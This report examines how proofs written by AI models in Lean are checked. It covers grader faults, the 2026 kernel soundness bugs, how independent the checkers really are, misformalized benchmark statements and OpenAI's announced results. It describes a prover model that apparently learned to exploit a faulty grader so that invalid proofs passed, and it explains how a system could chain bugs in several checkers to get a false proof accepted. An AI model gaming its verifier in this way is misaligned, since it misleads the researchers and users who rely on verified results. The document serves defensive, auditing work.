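The kernel had never accepted any of the three, so this was not a soundness bug, as Patrick Massot insisted in the thread. Rob Lewis adapted an autograder for student homework, which caught the fault when it looked up the theorem by name and found nothing. The axiom listing would also have failed in Lean 4.9.0, because it could not find the theorem. According to Rute, Lean4checker would not have been enough, because it replays whatever the compiled file contains without checking whether a particular theorem is there.

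While investigating, Thomas Zhu found a separate fault in the axiom listing of Lean 4.19. The listing showed no axioms for certain theorems that used `sorry`. Lean printed an error when it compiled those theorems, so a grader that checked for errors as well as axioms would have been safe.

The model may have learned this trick in training, since reinforcement learning with a faulty reward would encourage it, but nobody in the thread had the training records to confirm this. Huajian Xin had not seen `apply?` in the previous model's proofs. Zhu observed that the smaller, 7-billion-parameter version of V2 brought in an irrelevant concept that happened to trigger the fault, and concluded that the model had probably discovered and exploited it.

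Sources disagree about which versions of Lean had the fault. Zhu put it at 4.12 and earlier, while Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, say it affected versions before 4.20. The symptoms had changed by Lean 4.15. When Kim Morrison ran the autograder on an example in that version, the theorem was in the environment but contained `sorry`. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also list the fault as one that Comparator does not address. Comparator's documented steps suggest that it does, because a missing theorem cannot match the challenge file and `sorryAx` is not a permitted axiom.

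### Auditing the rewards in 2026

Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, measured how much this kind of fault can inflate results. They tested the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on PutnamBench with Lean 4.15. Their ordinary grader compiled each proof and looked for `sorry`. They then ran the axiom listing on every proof that passed and removed any that depended on `sorryAx`.

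They compared two ways of using the model. In one, the model wrote a fixed number of separate proofs for each problem. In the other, a tree search proposed intermediate steps and concentrated on the most promising ones.

| Method | Attempts per problem | Problems solved before the audit | Problems solved after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate proofs | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Separate proofs | 128 | 18 | 10 |
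| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 |

The audit removed between 31% and 44% of the problems that had been counted as solved. It also reduced the apparent benefit of extra attempts. Going from 32 separate proofs to 128 seemed to solve five more problems, but after the audit the gain was only one. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences may be due to chance.

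The tree search used the compiler's verdicts as part of its reward, so invalid proofs that the compiler accepted made some branches look more promising than they were. Removing these proofs afterwards corrects the score but does not undo their effect on the search. The experiment did not train the model, so it does not show how the same false accepts would have affected the model's weights.

Whether the fault appears also depends on the model. Vamshi and Yang found no accepted proof that relied on `sorryAx` from two other provers, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and a 7-billion-parameter Kimina model, on any of their four benchmarks. A team that had tested its grader only with those models would have missed the fault. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend using patched versions of Lean, checking the axiom listing, and using the strictest possible verification for training rewards. Checking the axiom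 listing would have caught every invalid proof that Vamshi and Yang removed, and it needs no replay.

### Letting compiled code decide

Calculation can settle some statements, such as the claim that 67108865 is divisible by 5. Lean's `decide` tactic produces a proof that the kernel checks by doing the calculation itself. The kernel is slow at long calculations, so Lean also offers `native_decide`, which compiles the calculation to machine code, runs it, and accepts the result as an axiom, leaving the kernel no proof of the result to check.

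Using `native_decide` adds Lean's compiler to the trusted code, along with many hand-written shortcuts. A library author can give a function a simple logical definition and tell the compiler to run a faster program instead. Lean does not check that the two agree. If they differ on even one input, the kernel can prove one result and `native_decide` can prove the opposite, and any statement can be proved from that contradiction.

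In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits used a mismatch of this kind in a string function to get blue check marks for a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, as described in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. The fault affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. The kernel was not at fault, and the axiom listing showed the extra axiom. Lean's developers fixed the function within five days.

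Before version 4.29, every use of native evaluation appeared in the listing under one general axiom, `Lean.trustCompiler`. Newer versions of `native_decide` create a separate axiom for each calculation, so a reader can see which results a proof assumes. External checkers cannot confirm these results because they have no access to Lean's compiler.

Graders that permit only the three standard axioms reject all proofs that rely on native evaluation, including those whose calculations are right. The Lean Language Reference, however, calls native evaluation generally trustworthy inside vetted tactics such as `bv_decide`, which proves facts about fixed-length binary numbers. A candidate that can choose what to evaluate is riskier, because it can look for an input on which the compiled code is wrong. The instructions for the h1 prover in *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving*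 (2026) allow `native_decide` and `sorry` while the system is exploring, but SafeVerify rejects a final proof that depends on either.

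## Kernel bugs and independent checkers

A grader that uses Comparator still depends on a kernel to decide whether the proof is valid. If the kernel has a soundness bug, it may accept a proof of `False`, and therefore of any theorem, while the axiom listing still looks clean. Between 22 July and 21 August 2026, Lean's developers released fixes for eight such bugs. People working with AI models had found at least five of them. *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), a polemic against automated proving, uses the mathematician Terence Tao's phrase for the episode, the "summer of Lean soundness bugs".

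### Two bugs in one week

Lean 4.32.1, released on 22 July, fixed a bug in the kernel's handling of opaque definitions, whose contents are hidden from later proofs. The kernel rejected ordinary definitions and theorems that contained a free variable (one that nothing has introduced), but it did not check opaque definitions for free variables. According to the Lean (2026) release notes, Patrick Hulin found the bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model.

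A candidate could exploit this only by running its own code in the same process as the kernel, where such code already had more direct ways to cheat. Comparator was safe because it does not run the candidate's code in that process.

The next bug did get past Comparator. It came to light through the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about repeatedly halving a number if it is even, and tripling it and adding 1 if it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" that contained no `sorry` and used no axioms. The official kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

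On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of `False` and reported the kernel bug behind it. Lean's developers had a fix an hour later and released it the same day in version 4.32.2. They then wrote a postmortem, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

The bug was in the code for nested inductive types, such as a tree in which each node holds a list of smaller trees. To handle such a type, the kernel generates an auxiliary type that stands in for "list of trees". Some containers have a phantom parameter, one that none of their fields use. When the kernel generated the auxiliary type, it dropped the argument for a phantom parameter and never type-checked it. An ill-typed expression in that position could lead to a proof of `False`.

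Lean's front end, which processes ordinary source code, catches the ill-typed expression, so an honest user would not have run into the bug. Exploiting it takes a program that sends the definition directly to the kernel. But the bad definition is preserved on export, so Comparator's replay through the official kernel would have accepted it.

Nanoda did check the argument that the official kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug in its handling of projections, which are expressions that take one field out of a structured object. A projection names the object's type, and nanoda did not verify that name. Jeremy Chen had reported this bug, and a fix was available a week before Gopinathan's report, but the Collatz file passed the older version. The false proof passed both checkers because the argument that the official kernel skipped contained an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted.

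Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested another explanation for the timing: models strong enough to find this bug had only just become available.

*The Industrialization of Noise* attributes nanoda's failure to blind spots it shared with Lean's design, but the postmortem contradicts this. Carneiro's Lean4Lean would have been a better example, because its code for inductive types is ported from the official kernel and had the same bug.

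Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, used the bug to prove 0 = 1 in Lean 4.31.0. Replaying the proof with Lean's own leanchecker did not expose the bug, because leanchecker runs the same kernel. Brossard's advisory, dated 2 August, wrongly stated that no stable release contained the fix. According to VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections*, the bug affects stable versions before 4.32.2.

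### The August fixes

The Lean (2026) notes for version 4.33.0, released on 10 August, list twelve changes to the kernel and related code. The notes cover three soundness bugs besides the two from July. In the first, the kernel failed to recognize some universe levels that could be `Prop`. In the second, it allowed names that could clash with the ones it generates for nested types. The third was in Lean's module system. Only the universe-level bug affected Comparator, and running nanoda as well would have protected a grader from it.

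On 21 August, version 4.33.1 fixed three more ways to prove `False`. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported all three, using the company's internal models.

One bug was in the check for whether an expression is a proposition. Lean treats all proofs of the same proposition as equal, a rule called proof irrelevance, which makes it unsafe to extract data from a proof. For example, one proof that an even number exists might use 2 and another might use 4. If a program could extract the number, 2 would equal 4. The kernel therefore checks whether it is dealing with a proposition before it allows a field to be extracted. For some inputs the calculation got stuck, and the kernel concluded "not a proposition" when it should have rejected the input. A second file contained a copy of the faulty code and needed its own fix. Nanoda also accepted the false proof, but Lean's developers believe that Lean4Lean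 does not have the bug.

Another bug was in the kernel's record of which expressions it had already found equal. As Broekhoff's example showed, the kernel can find that a equals b and b equals c but fail to find that a equals c. The record put all three in one group, so after comparing the first two pairs, the kernel would report that a equals c. That answer is correct, but the kernel would have given a different one before those comparisons. A crafted input could exploit the change to obtain a recursor whose type disagreed with its computation rule, and from that a proof of `False`. The developers replaced the groups with a list of the exact pairs compared. An OpenAI agent had produced two different exploits, and nanoda rejects both.

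### Faults below the kernel

Selsam's remaining report described an overflow in the Lean runtime, which manages memory for Lean programs. The runtime counts the references to each object and frees the object when the count reaches zero. The count had only 32 bits, and if it overflowed, the runtime could free an object that the kernel was still using. A candidate could use this to prove `False` on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory. That figure probably comes from the size of the references, since a signed 32-bit counter overflows after about 2.1 billion of them, which take up about 17 GB at 8 bytes each. The runtime now stops counting at the limit and never frees the object.

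The Lean (2026) notes for 4.33.1 also report a problem with GMP, which Lean uses for arithmetic on large numbers. Versions before 6.3.0 have bugs that can make Lean accept false results in rare cases, and the portable Linux releases of Lean had been using version 6.1.2. Lean now requires 6.3.0 or newer. By default, the kernel also rejects numbers larger than 128 MB, partly because GMP has been used less at such sizes.

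The memory fault did not affect Nanoda because Nanoda does not use the Lean runtime. Lean4Lean is written in Lean and does use the runtime. Carneiro's proofs about Lean4Lean's algorithms would not rule out such a fault, because they assume that the machine executes the checker's code correctly.

The table lists the faults for which the release notes identify the missing check or the faulty component. The Comparator column assumes that Comparator runs only the official kernel. "Probably" marks an inference from the Lean (2026) notes for version 4.34.0, which state that those faults matter to anyone who checks proofs from an untrusted source. A dash means the developers did not give an answer.

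| Fixed in | What was missing or wrong | Who found it | Survived Comparator? | Did nanoda catch it? | Did Lean4Lean catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1 | No check for free variables in opaque definitions | Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | No | — | — |
| 4.32.2 | No type check on arguments for phantom parameters of nested types | Kumar, with AI assistance | Yes | Yes, but an older version had an unrelated bug | No |
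| 4.33.0 | Failure to recognize universe levels that could be `Prop` | — | Yes | Yes | — |
| 4.33.0 | No check for clashes with names the kernel generates | — | No | — | — |
| 4.33.1 | Stuck calculation treated as "not a proposition" | Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | Probably | No | Believed to |
| 4.33.1 | Equality answers depended on earlier comparisons | Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | Probably | Yes | — |
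| 4.33.1 | Reference count could overflow | Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | Probably | Yes | — |
| 4.33.1 | Old GMP versions could miscalculate | — | — | Caught by any checker that does not use GMP | — |

Version 4.34.0 followed on 14 September. Its notes describe Selsam's three bugs again and extra defensive checks, but list no other soundness bugs in the kernel.

### What a second checker adds

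Suppose one checker misses a given bad proof with probability p and another misses it with probability q. If the misses are independent, both checkers miss it with probability pq. For two checkers that each miss 1% of bad proofs, that is one in 10,000. If the misses have a correlation ρ, the probability becomes

$$P(\text{both miss}) = pq + \rho\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}$$

With p and q still at 1%, a correlation of only 0.1 raises the joint rate to about 0.11%, eleven times the rate for independent checkers. A correlation of 0.5 raises it to about 0.5%, so the second checker removes only half of the first checker's false accepts.

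On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a central unsolved problem in mathematics, found with the company's Claude model. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, far too long for anyone to read, so trust in it depends on software checks. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the Lean FRO ran it through Lean's checker and announced "full confidence" the next day. The article argues that a bug in one kernel is unlikely to be in another, since people have written versions in several programming languages.

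Checkers written in different languages can share a bug. The official kernel is in C++ and nanoda is in Rust, but both accepted the same false proof because of the August bug about propositions. Using another language prevents some shared faults, such as errors in memory management, but two programmers can still misunderstand the same rule or overlook the same case.

Even when checkers have independent bugs, using several of them gives less protection against someone who is looking for those bugs. The formula assumes a fixed bad proof, but an AI system can keep changing its proof until it passes. It will succeed if it can find a bug in each checker and exploit them all with one proof. In July, both conditions held for the official kernel and the older nanoda.

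Bugs in two checkers cannot always be combined, though. The Collatz file worked because the official kernel ignored the expression that triggered nanoda's bug. If the kernel had checked that expression properly, the file could not have combined the two bugs in this way. Lean's developers therefore still recommend a second checker, provided that both are up to date.

The two external checkers also had different bugs. The current version of nanoda rejects the Collatz proof, which exploits a bug that Lean4Lean shared. Lean4Lean apparently rejects the false proof about propositions, which nanoda accepted. A grader that required approval from Lean's kernel and both checkers would probably have rejected both proofs.

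### The Lean Kernel Arena

The Lean Kernel Arena is a public test suite for Lean checkers. It gives each checker a text file containing an exported proof and records whether the checker accepts the proof, as Breitner explained in January (Zulip Chat Archive, 2026). It does not test the sandbox or the comparison of statements.

In late November, Lean Kernel Arena listed 36 checkers, 97 invalid proofs that a checker should reject and 150 valid ones that it should accept. An earlier page, Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"*, listed only 49 invalid proofs and 102 valid ones. The official kernel, nanoda and Lean4Lean reject all 97 invalid proofs, but Lean4Lean also wrongly rejects some valid ones and accepts only 143 of the 150. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"*, the Arena records any failure of nanoda as a rejection, so a crash on an invalid proof counts as a correct answer.

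A perfect score shows that a checker handles the faults people have already turned into tests, but it is much weaker evidence about undiscovered bugs. The Arena's results are more useful as evidence on whether checkers fail independently. Nine checkers accept at least one invalid proof, and six of them accept the same one, a test of the computation rules for nested types. The six are written in five languages and, judging by their names, include two pairs of close relatives. If their mistakes were independent, their overall error rates imply that they would all accept a given invalid proof less than once in a million cases, even counting each pair as one checker. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because it uses the test with the most failures and the Arena's tests target places where checkers tend to go wrong, but a discrepancy this large is hard to explain without shared mistakes.

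There are also fewer separate designs than checkers. Sonanoda is a modified copy of nanoda, and Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes Lean4Lean as "not really an independent implementation". A grader choosing a second checker should look at where its code came from before its score.

Speed is no longer much of an obstacle. The Arena measured the processor time each checker takes to check Mathlib: 33.7 minutes for the official kernel, 16 minutes for nanoda, and 63 seconds for nano-lean, the fastest. Nano-lean also gets all 247 of the valid and invalid proofs right. But speed usually comes from shortcuts, and the faulty record of equal expressions was one such shortcut.

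### Whether the bugs will run out

There is a good case that Lean's kernels are converging towards correctness. The Collatz bug was a mistake in the program, not in Lean's logic. A kernel is a small program with a fixed job, so it can contain only a limited number of mistakes, and each fix removes one. The developers can then add the false proof to their tests, as they did with Selsam's. After the Collatz bug, the Lean FRO promised to invest in hardening, testing and more independent checkers.

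The defensive checks could also protect against undiscovered bugs. The kernel used to install the recursors it generated without checking them. Since version 4.33.1 it has checked each recursor's type and that every computation rule produces a result of the right type, which would stop a malformed recursor whatever bug had produced it.

Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, was less reassuring about the near future. "This is going to keep happening," he said of the Collatz bug, because AI systems are very good at exploiting kernel faults. *The Industrialization of Noise* goes further and argues that generating proofs at scale will break the checkers meant to guarantee them. The summer's record supports de Moura's prediction better than the paper's conclusion. Models found several bugs in quick succession, but the people using the models reported or published the bugs, and fixes followed.

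The record covers only the bugs that became public. Gopinathan identified the Collatz bug within three days of a claim to have settled one of the best-known problems in mathematics. A false proof of an obscure lemma would have drawn far less attention. The kernel also keeps changing, which can introduce new bugs. One release without a new soundness bug, less than a month after 4.33.1, is too little evidence that none are left.

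A proof accepted by a faulty kernel can be checked again once the kernel is fixed. Brossard recommends that organizations using Lean for security-critical work rerun their existing proofs on the patched kernel. A grader that keeps its exported proofs can do the same whenever a new bug is found, and withdraw its verdict on any proof that now fails.

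## Whether the formal statement says what was asked

Comparator's challenge file stops a candidate from swapping the theorem for an easier one, but somebody still has to write the theorem in that file correctly. Researchers call a formal statement that does not match the problem a misformalization. It leads to a false accept if the statement is easier than the problem, and to a false reject if the statement is false, because then no proof exists.

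### How a translation goes wrong

Lean's natural numbers start at 0, while many problems are about positive integers. This version of Fermat's Last Theorem leaves out the condition that the numbers are positive:

```lean
theorem flt (a b c n : ℕ) (hn : 2 < n) : a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

It is false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. Every prover will fail on it, however good it is.

Hypotheses can also contradict each other. An early version of a problem in CombiBench, a benchmark of combinatorics problems, needed N to be the smallest period of a sequence W. In simplified form, its hypotheses were:

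```lean
(hN : 0 < N) (hmin : ∀ N' < N, ¬ Periodic W N')
```

Here N' can be 0, and every sequence has period 0 because shifting it by zero places changes nothing. The two hypotheses therefore contradict each other, so any conclusion follows from them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out that a prover could solve the problem without doing any combinatorics.

Other errors come from Lean's conventions. A Lean function has to return a value for every input of its type, so library authors choose values for cases that ordinary mathematics excludes. On the natural numbers, 2 − 3 is 0. Suppose someone writes the first half of the square-root specification, r² ≤ n, as "n − r² is at least 0":

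```lean
theorem isqrt_correct (n : Nat) :
    0 ≤ n - isqrt n * isqrt n ∧ n < (isqrt n + 1) * (isqrt n + 1)
```

The first half is now true whatever `isqrt` returns. A program that returns n satisfies both halves, so the kernel would accept a proof that it is correct, even though it gives 16 as the square root of 16.

Lean also defines division by zero as zero. No real number has a reciprocal of 0, but Lean accepts this proof that one does:

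```lean
example : ∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0 := ⟨0, by simp⟩
```

A definition may not mean what its name suggests. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a paper about a collection of research problems in Lean that began at Google DeepMind, gives this example:

```lean
def Polynomial.HasOddCoeffs (f : Polynomial ℤ) : Prop :=
  ∀ i : ℕ, Odd (f.coeff i)
```

In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every natural number i, and those above its degree are all 0, which is even. No polynomial can therefore satisfy a definition that requires every coefficient to be odd, so any theorem that begins "for every polynomial with odd coefficients" is vacuously true. The corrected version requires only the coefficients up to the degree to be odd.

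Sometimes the formal statement faithfully translates a source that is itself wrong. The collection includes many problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. One of them, Problem 728, asked for a, b and n such that a! b! divides n! (a + b − n)!, with a and b both larger than εn and a + b > n + C log n, for given positive numbers ε and C. If ε is less than 1, setting a = n makes the two products equal for every b, so any large enough b solves the problem. The corrected statement adds an upper limit on a + b, which rules out this solution.

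In long AI-written formalizations, a hypothesis added as a stopgap can also stay in the final theorem. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) describes asking GPT-5.6 Sol to formalize almost an entire research paper. The model worked for eight days and found gaps in the original arguments that several AI reviews had missed. But the Lean version of the main theorem did not fully match the manuscript. In two of its branches it relied on extra hypotheses that the model had not derived from the paper's assumptions. An axiom listing does not show hypotheses in the theorem's statement, so only someone who reads the statement will notice them.

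### How common the errors are

The most thorough check of a single benchmark is *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025), which examined by hand all 488 problems in miniF2F, each stated in both English and Lean. It found that the two versions disagreed for more than half of the problems, and it corrected over 300 Lean statements. Sixteen of the original statements were impossible to prove, for reasons such as missing brackets. The corrected edition includes a Lean proof of every theorem, so all of its statements are provable.

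The table compares three provers on the test half of the benchmark before and after the corrections, with 32 attempts per problem.

| Prover | All test problems, before | All test problems, after | Solved of the 45 most simplified, before | Solved of the 45 most simplified, after | Solved of the 13 formerly unprovable, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 73.4% | 68.1% | 37 | 27 | 5 |
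| Goedel-V2 | 82.0% | 74.2% | 42 | 36 | 8 |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-7B | 65.2% | 59.0% | 33 | 24 | 5 |

Scores fell overall because many more problems had been too easy than had been impossible. The DeepSeek figures may include a few invalid proofs, since the team ran that model in Lean 4.9.0, the version with the `apply?` fault. A second corrected edition restores the original competition wording, so for some problems the prover also has to find the answer. On that edition, Goedel-V2 solved 72.5% of the problems and the DeepSeek model solved 64.4%.

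Ammanamanchi and colleagues covered more benchmarks in less depth. They ran automatic checkers on 10,318 statements from 13 editions of five benchmarks. The checkers issued 4,833 warnings, and in 398 cases they also produced mechanical proof of a fault, such as a counterexample. These totals are not error rates, because different editions repeat the same problems and 199 of the 398 proven faults are axioms or gaps in one benchmark, ProverBench.

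To see the effect on scores, the team corrected 20 unprovable statements by hand. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter Kimina model had solved none of them before the corrections. Afterward, they solved 3 and 2. Pass rates fell, however, when the team switched from ProofNet, a set of 371 undergraduate problems, to ProofNet#, a version in which people had repaired statements that were too weak. A benchmark can contain both kinds of error, and its overall score may then look about right even though many of its problems are wrong.

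The Formal Conjectures collection has 7,559 statements, of which 1,642 are open problems. Its contributors had fixed 291 misformalizations by the latest version of its paper. In 140 of them, the formal version misrepresented the text, for instance by leaving out a hypothesis. Another 103 came from features of Lean that the translator had overlooked, such as subtraction that stops at zero. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) reports 511 fixes and 3,604 statements for the same collection on 2 October 2026, so the two papers are probably counting different things.

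Counts of fixes include only the errors that somebody noticed, so an audit of a random sample gives a better estimate of the true error rate. The maintainers drew 100 statements from those that are not open problems and checked them by hand and with language models. They found 14 that did not match their sources. Seven were still valid problems of at least the same difficulty, four were unprovable and three were too weak. The effect on scores is small, since the unprovable statements limit a prover's score to 96% and at most two of the weak ones have a trivial proof. But 43 of the 100 statements were simple facts about definitions, so the error rate for research problems may be above 14%.

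The Annals dataset shows how often human review can miss mistakes. It contains theorem statements from 50 papers in a leading mathematics journal. People wrote and reviewed the formal statements, then ran three audits with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. The audits found mistakes in the formalizations of 11 papers (22%). In seven other cases, the published theorem was false as stated because the paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. The team corrected everything before release, so these mistakes never affected a prover's score.

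### Ways to check a statement

Rute (2025), in *Checking large AI generated projects*, recommends that readers of an AI-written proof read the main theorem and every new definition it uses, and trace those back to definitions that many people already rely on. They do not need to read the proof itself. When an AI system called Gauss formalized a strong form of the prime number theorem in 2025, the statement needed only one definition from outside Mathlib. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a discussion that Rute (2025) opened, Timothy Chow thought that famous conjectures were the easier case, and that an ordinary referee would struggle to confirm that a Lean theorem matches some lemma in a preprint, even with the author's help.

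Experts can also disagree about what counts as an error. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give a ProofNet problem from linear algebra as an example of a missing hypothesis. The problem is to find a subspace U that a linear map sends onto its range and that meets the map's null space only at zero. The Lean version omits the condition that the vector space is finite-dimensional, which they call essential. But the theorem holds without it because, by the axiom of choice, every subspace has a complement, and any complement of the null space can serve as U. The Lean statement is therefore true and more general than the textbook's.

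#### Translation back into words

An autoformalizer is software that translates ordinary mathematics into Lean. Developers often grade its output by having one language model translate the Lean back into English and another compare the result with the original. Ospanov and colleagues tested this method on an autoformalizer called Herald. The automatic judge passed about 97% of Herald's miniF2F translations, but human Lean experts passed only 66%. For the Kimina autoformalizer, the figures were 98% and 89%.

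Repeated attempts may explain part of the gap. Each autoformalizer had 128 tries per problem, and the experts looked only at the first translation that compiled. Suppose all 128 translations of a problem are wrong, and the judge accepts each with a probability of just 3%. If its mistakes are independent, it will accept at least one with probability

$$1 - 0.97^{128} \approx 0.98$$

With a single try per problem, the judge was stricter than the experts. It passed 49.6% of Herald's translations of the test problems, while the experts passed 55.3%.

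Translation errors matter most when a system must get from an English problem to a Lean proof by itself. On the original miniF2F test set, the best combination of autoformalizer and prover produced proofs that Lean accepted for 77.5% of problems. Excluding proofs of excessively simplified versions lowered this to 49.2%, so more than a third of the accepted proofs did not solve the problem the competition set.

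Language models can also compare the English and the Lean directly. Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to look for six kinds of error in 92 problems. It found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of the errors it reported were real, so a person would have to dismiss about three false alarms for every real error. The test set came from problems with known errors, and a larger share of the reports would be false in a typical benchmark, where errors are rarer. The Annals audits used newer models and found real mistakes, though the paper does not report how many false alarms people had to check.

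Models are less reliable when they review their own statements. *AI4SLT* (2026), a paper on an AI-assisted formalization of statistical learning theory, reports three faulty statements that several rounds of self-review missed. The AI agent kept failing to complete the proofs and proposed larger and larger rewrites, until a person found counterexamples to the statements. The paper recommends rechecking the statement when a `sorry` persists.

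#### Trying to prove the opposite

Misformalized statements are often false, so a prover can look for them by trying to prove the negation. DeepMind's AlphaProof regularly tries to prove and disprove statements throughout the Formal Conjectures collection. If the kernel accepts a disproof, the formal statement is false. A person then has to work out whether the translation was wrong or the system has refuted the original conjecture.

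A search for disproofs can miss faulty statements. AlphaProof found no disproofs in ten runs on the 100 sampled statements, four of which the audit judged unprovable. Such a search also can't catch a statement that is too weak, because a weak statement is usually true. The warning sign of a weak statement is a surprisingly easy proof.

Erdős Problem 124 is a disputed example. Boris Alexeev used Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, to solve it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that Aristotle exploited a weaker formulation than Erdős intended. The *Formal Conjectures* paper reports that the Lean statement contained an unintended extra hypothesis but that the proof never used it. Both accounts could be right, because the proof may have relied on a different weakness in the statement.

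#### Proving consequences and equivalences

Trying to prove that the polynomial x + 1 has odd coefficients is a simple test that would have exposed the faulty definition. The Formal Conjectures collection includes 2,144 test statements of this kind. Rute suggests going further and proving theorems that determine the defined object uniquely. An AI system can prove these theorems, but a person still has to read their statements.

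Another check is to prove that two definitions agree. The original ProofNet had no ready-made Lean definition of a perfect set, so it stated in full that the set is closed and equal to its set of cluster points. Mathlib later added a definition called `Perfect`. A proof that the two agree for every set would connect the handwritten version to one that many other theorems use.

This works less well for complete theorems. Any two true statements are logically equivalent, so "Fermat's Last Theorem holds if and only if 1 + 1 = 2" is a theorem. Once a prover can prove two formalizations separately, it can prove them equivalent, even if they are unrelated. An equivalence between theorems is informative only if its proof does not rely on proofs of the theorems. Two translators can also make the same mistake, such as forgetting to exclude zero, and their versions will then agree even though both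 are wrong.

### OpenAI's mathematical releases of 2026

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which announced ten results on long-standing problems. The company's model wrote a Lean proof for each, and OpenAI said it took responsibility for their correctness. The manuscripts run to 249 pages. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), the repository lists twelve main theorems, gives each one's name and location in the Lean code, and declares only the three standard axioms. It also contains challenge files for Comparator.

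A reader who only wants to know whether the theorems are true can therefore read twelve statements instead of 249 pages. This can still take a lot of work, because some of the results involve specialized objects such as von Neumann algebras, and the reader also has to check the definitions. The repository's review status is "agent-reviewed", and noze notes that peer review had not yet begun.

On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion and carries a million-dollar prize. The official problem can be settled by proving any one of four statements, and OpenAI claimed to have proved two of them. The Lean theorem came from the Formal Conjectures collection, and the *Formal Conjectures* paper reports that OpenAI changed only imports, notation and similar details. People outside OpenAI wrote the statement before the model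 had a proof, which is good evidence that it matches the official problem.

According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not match the one in the accompanying paper. Hansen believes that the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, the kernel has confirmed the theorem but not the argument that mathematicians have been reading.

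For the much larger October release, OpenAI gave its model roughly 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. A day later it withdrew three of the manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated the main argument of one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more manuscripts. Some of these revisions corrected claims or clarified hypotheses as well as repairing proofs.

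The repository gives Lean coverage as 42% of top-line results, which is about 156 results if each family counts once, or about 300 if each of the remaining 719 manuscripts does. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports a slightly different figure from a company representative, who said that about 50% of the results had been released without full verification. If the formal statements were wrong as often as those in the Formal Conjectures sample, between 22 and 42 of them would not match their manuscripts. This estimate is rough because the sample contained many easier statements and people wrote some of them.

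Kang and Kim report that the catalog of Lean proofs gives its own review status as "unchecked". It includes a theorem that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros whose real part is greater than 7/8, a weak form of the Riemann Hypothesis. In this case the statement is easy to check. With Mathlib's definitions, it could be as short as this:

```lean
theorem quasi_rh (s : ℂ) (hs : 7 / 8 < s.re) : riemannZeta s ≠ 0
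```

The only point that could mislead a reader is s = 1, where the zeta function is undefined in ordinary mathematics. Mathlib has to assign it a value there, and a reader would need to know that this value is not zero. Statements that depend on pages of new definitions take far longer to check.

Without a Lean proof, a reader has to check the whole argument. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in or near his field. He found seven relevant and only one verified in Lean.

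On 26 October, OpenAI said that its model had proved the existence part of the Yang–Mills problem, which asks whether a theory that physicists use every day has a sound mathematical basis. Hindustan Times reports that the company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Until it is published, outside readers have no statement to check, so they cannot compare the model's definition of "exists" with the one in the official problem.

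## How a hidden test suite grades a program

Most AI-written programs have no formal specification, so there is no theorem for a kernel to check. The grader has to run the program on chosen inputs and judge the results. Benchmark designers have two established procedures. One comes from programming contests, where the candidate is a short, complete program. The other comes from software projects, where the candidate is a change to a large existing codebase.

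### Contest problems

Suppose a problem gives a list of jobs, some of which must come before others, and asks for an order in which to do them all. Verhoeff, Furon and colleagues (2026), in *Guidelines for Producing a Programming Contest Problem Set*, explain how judges prepare such problems for the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC). Judges care about formal correctness, they write, but "judgment is based on testing". Preparation and grading go roughly like this:

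1. The judges write test inputs, or a generator program that produces them.
2. A validator program checks that every input obeys the problem statement. If job A must come before B and B before A, no order exists, so the input is invalid.
3. Several judges independently write reference solutions, in at least two families of programming languages. The output of a known correct program becomes the expected output.
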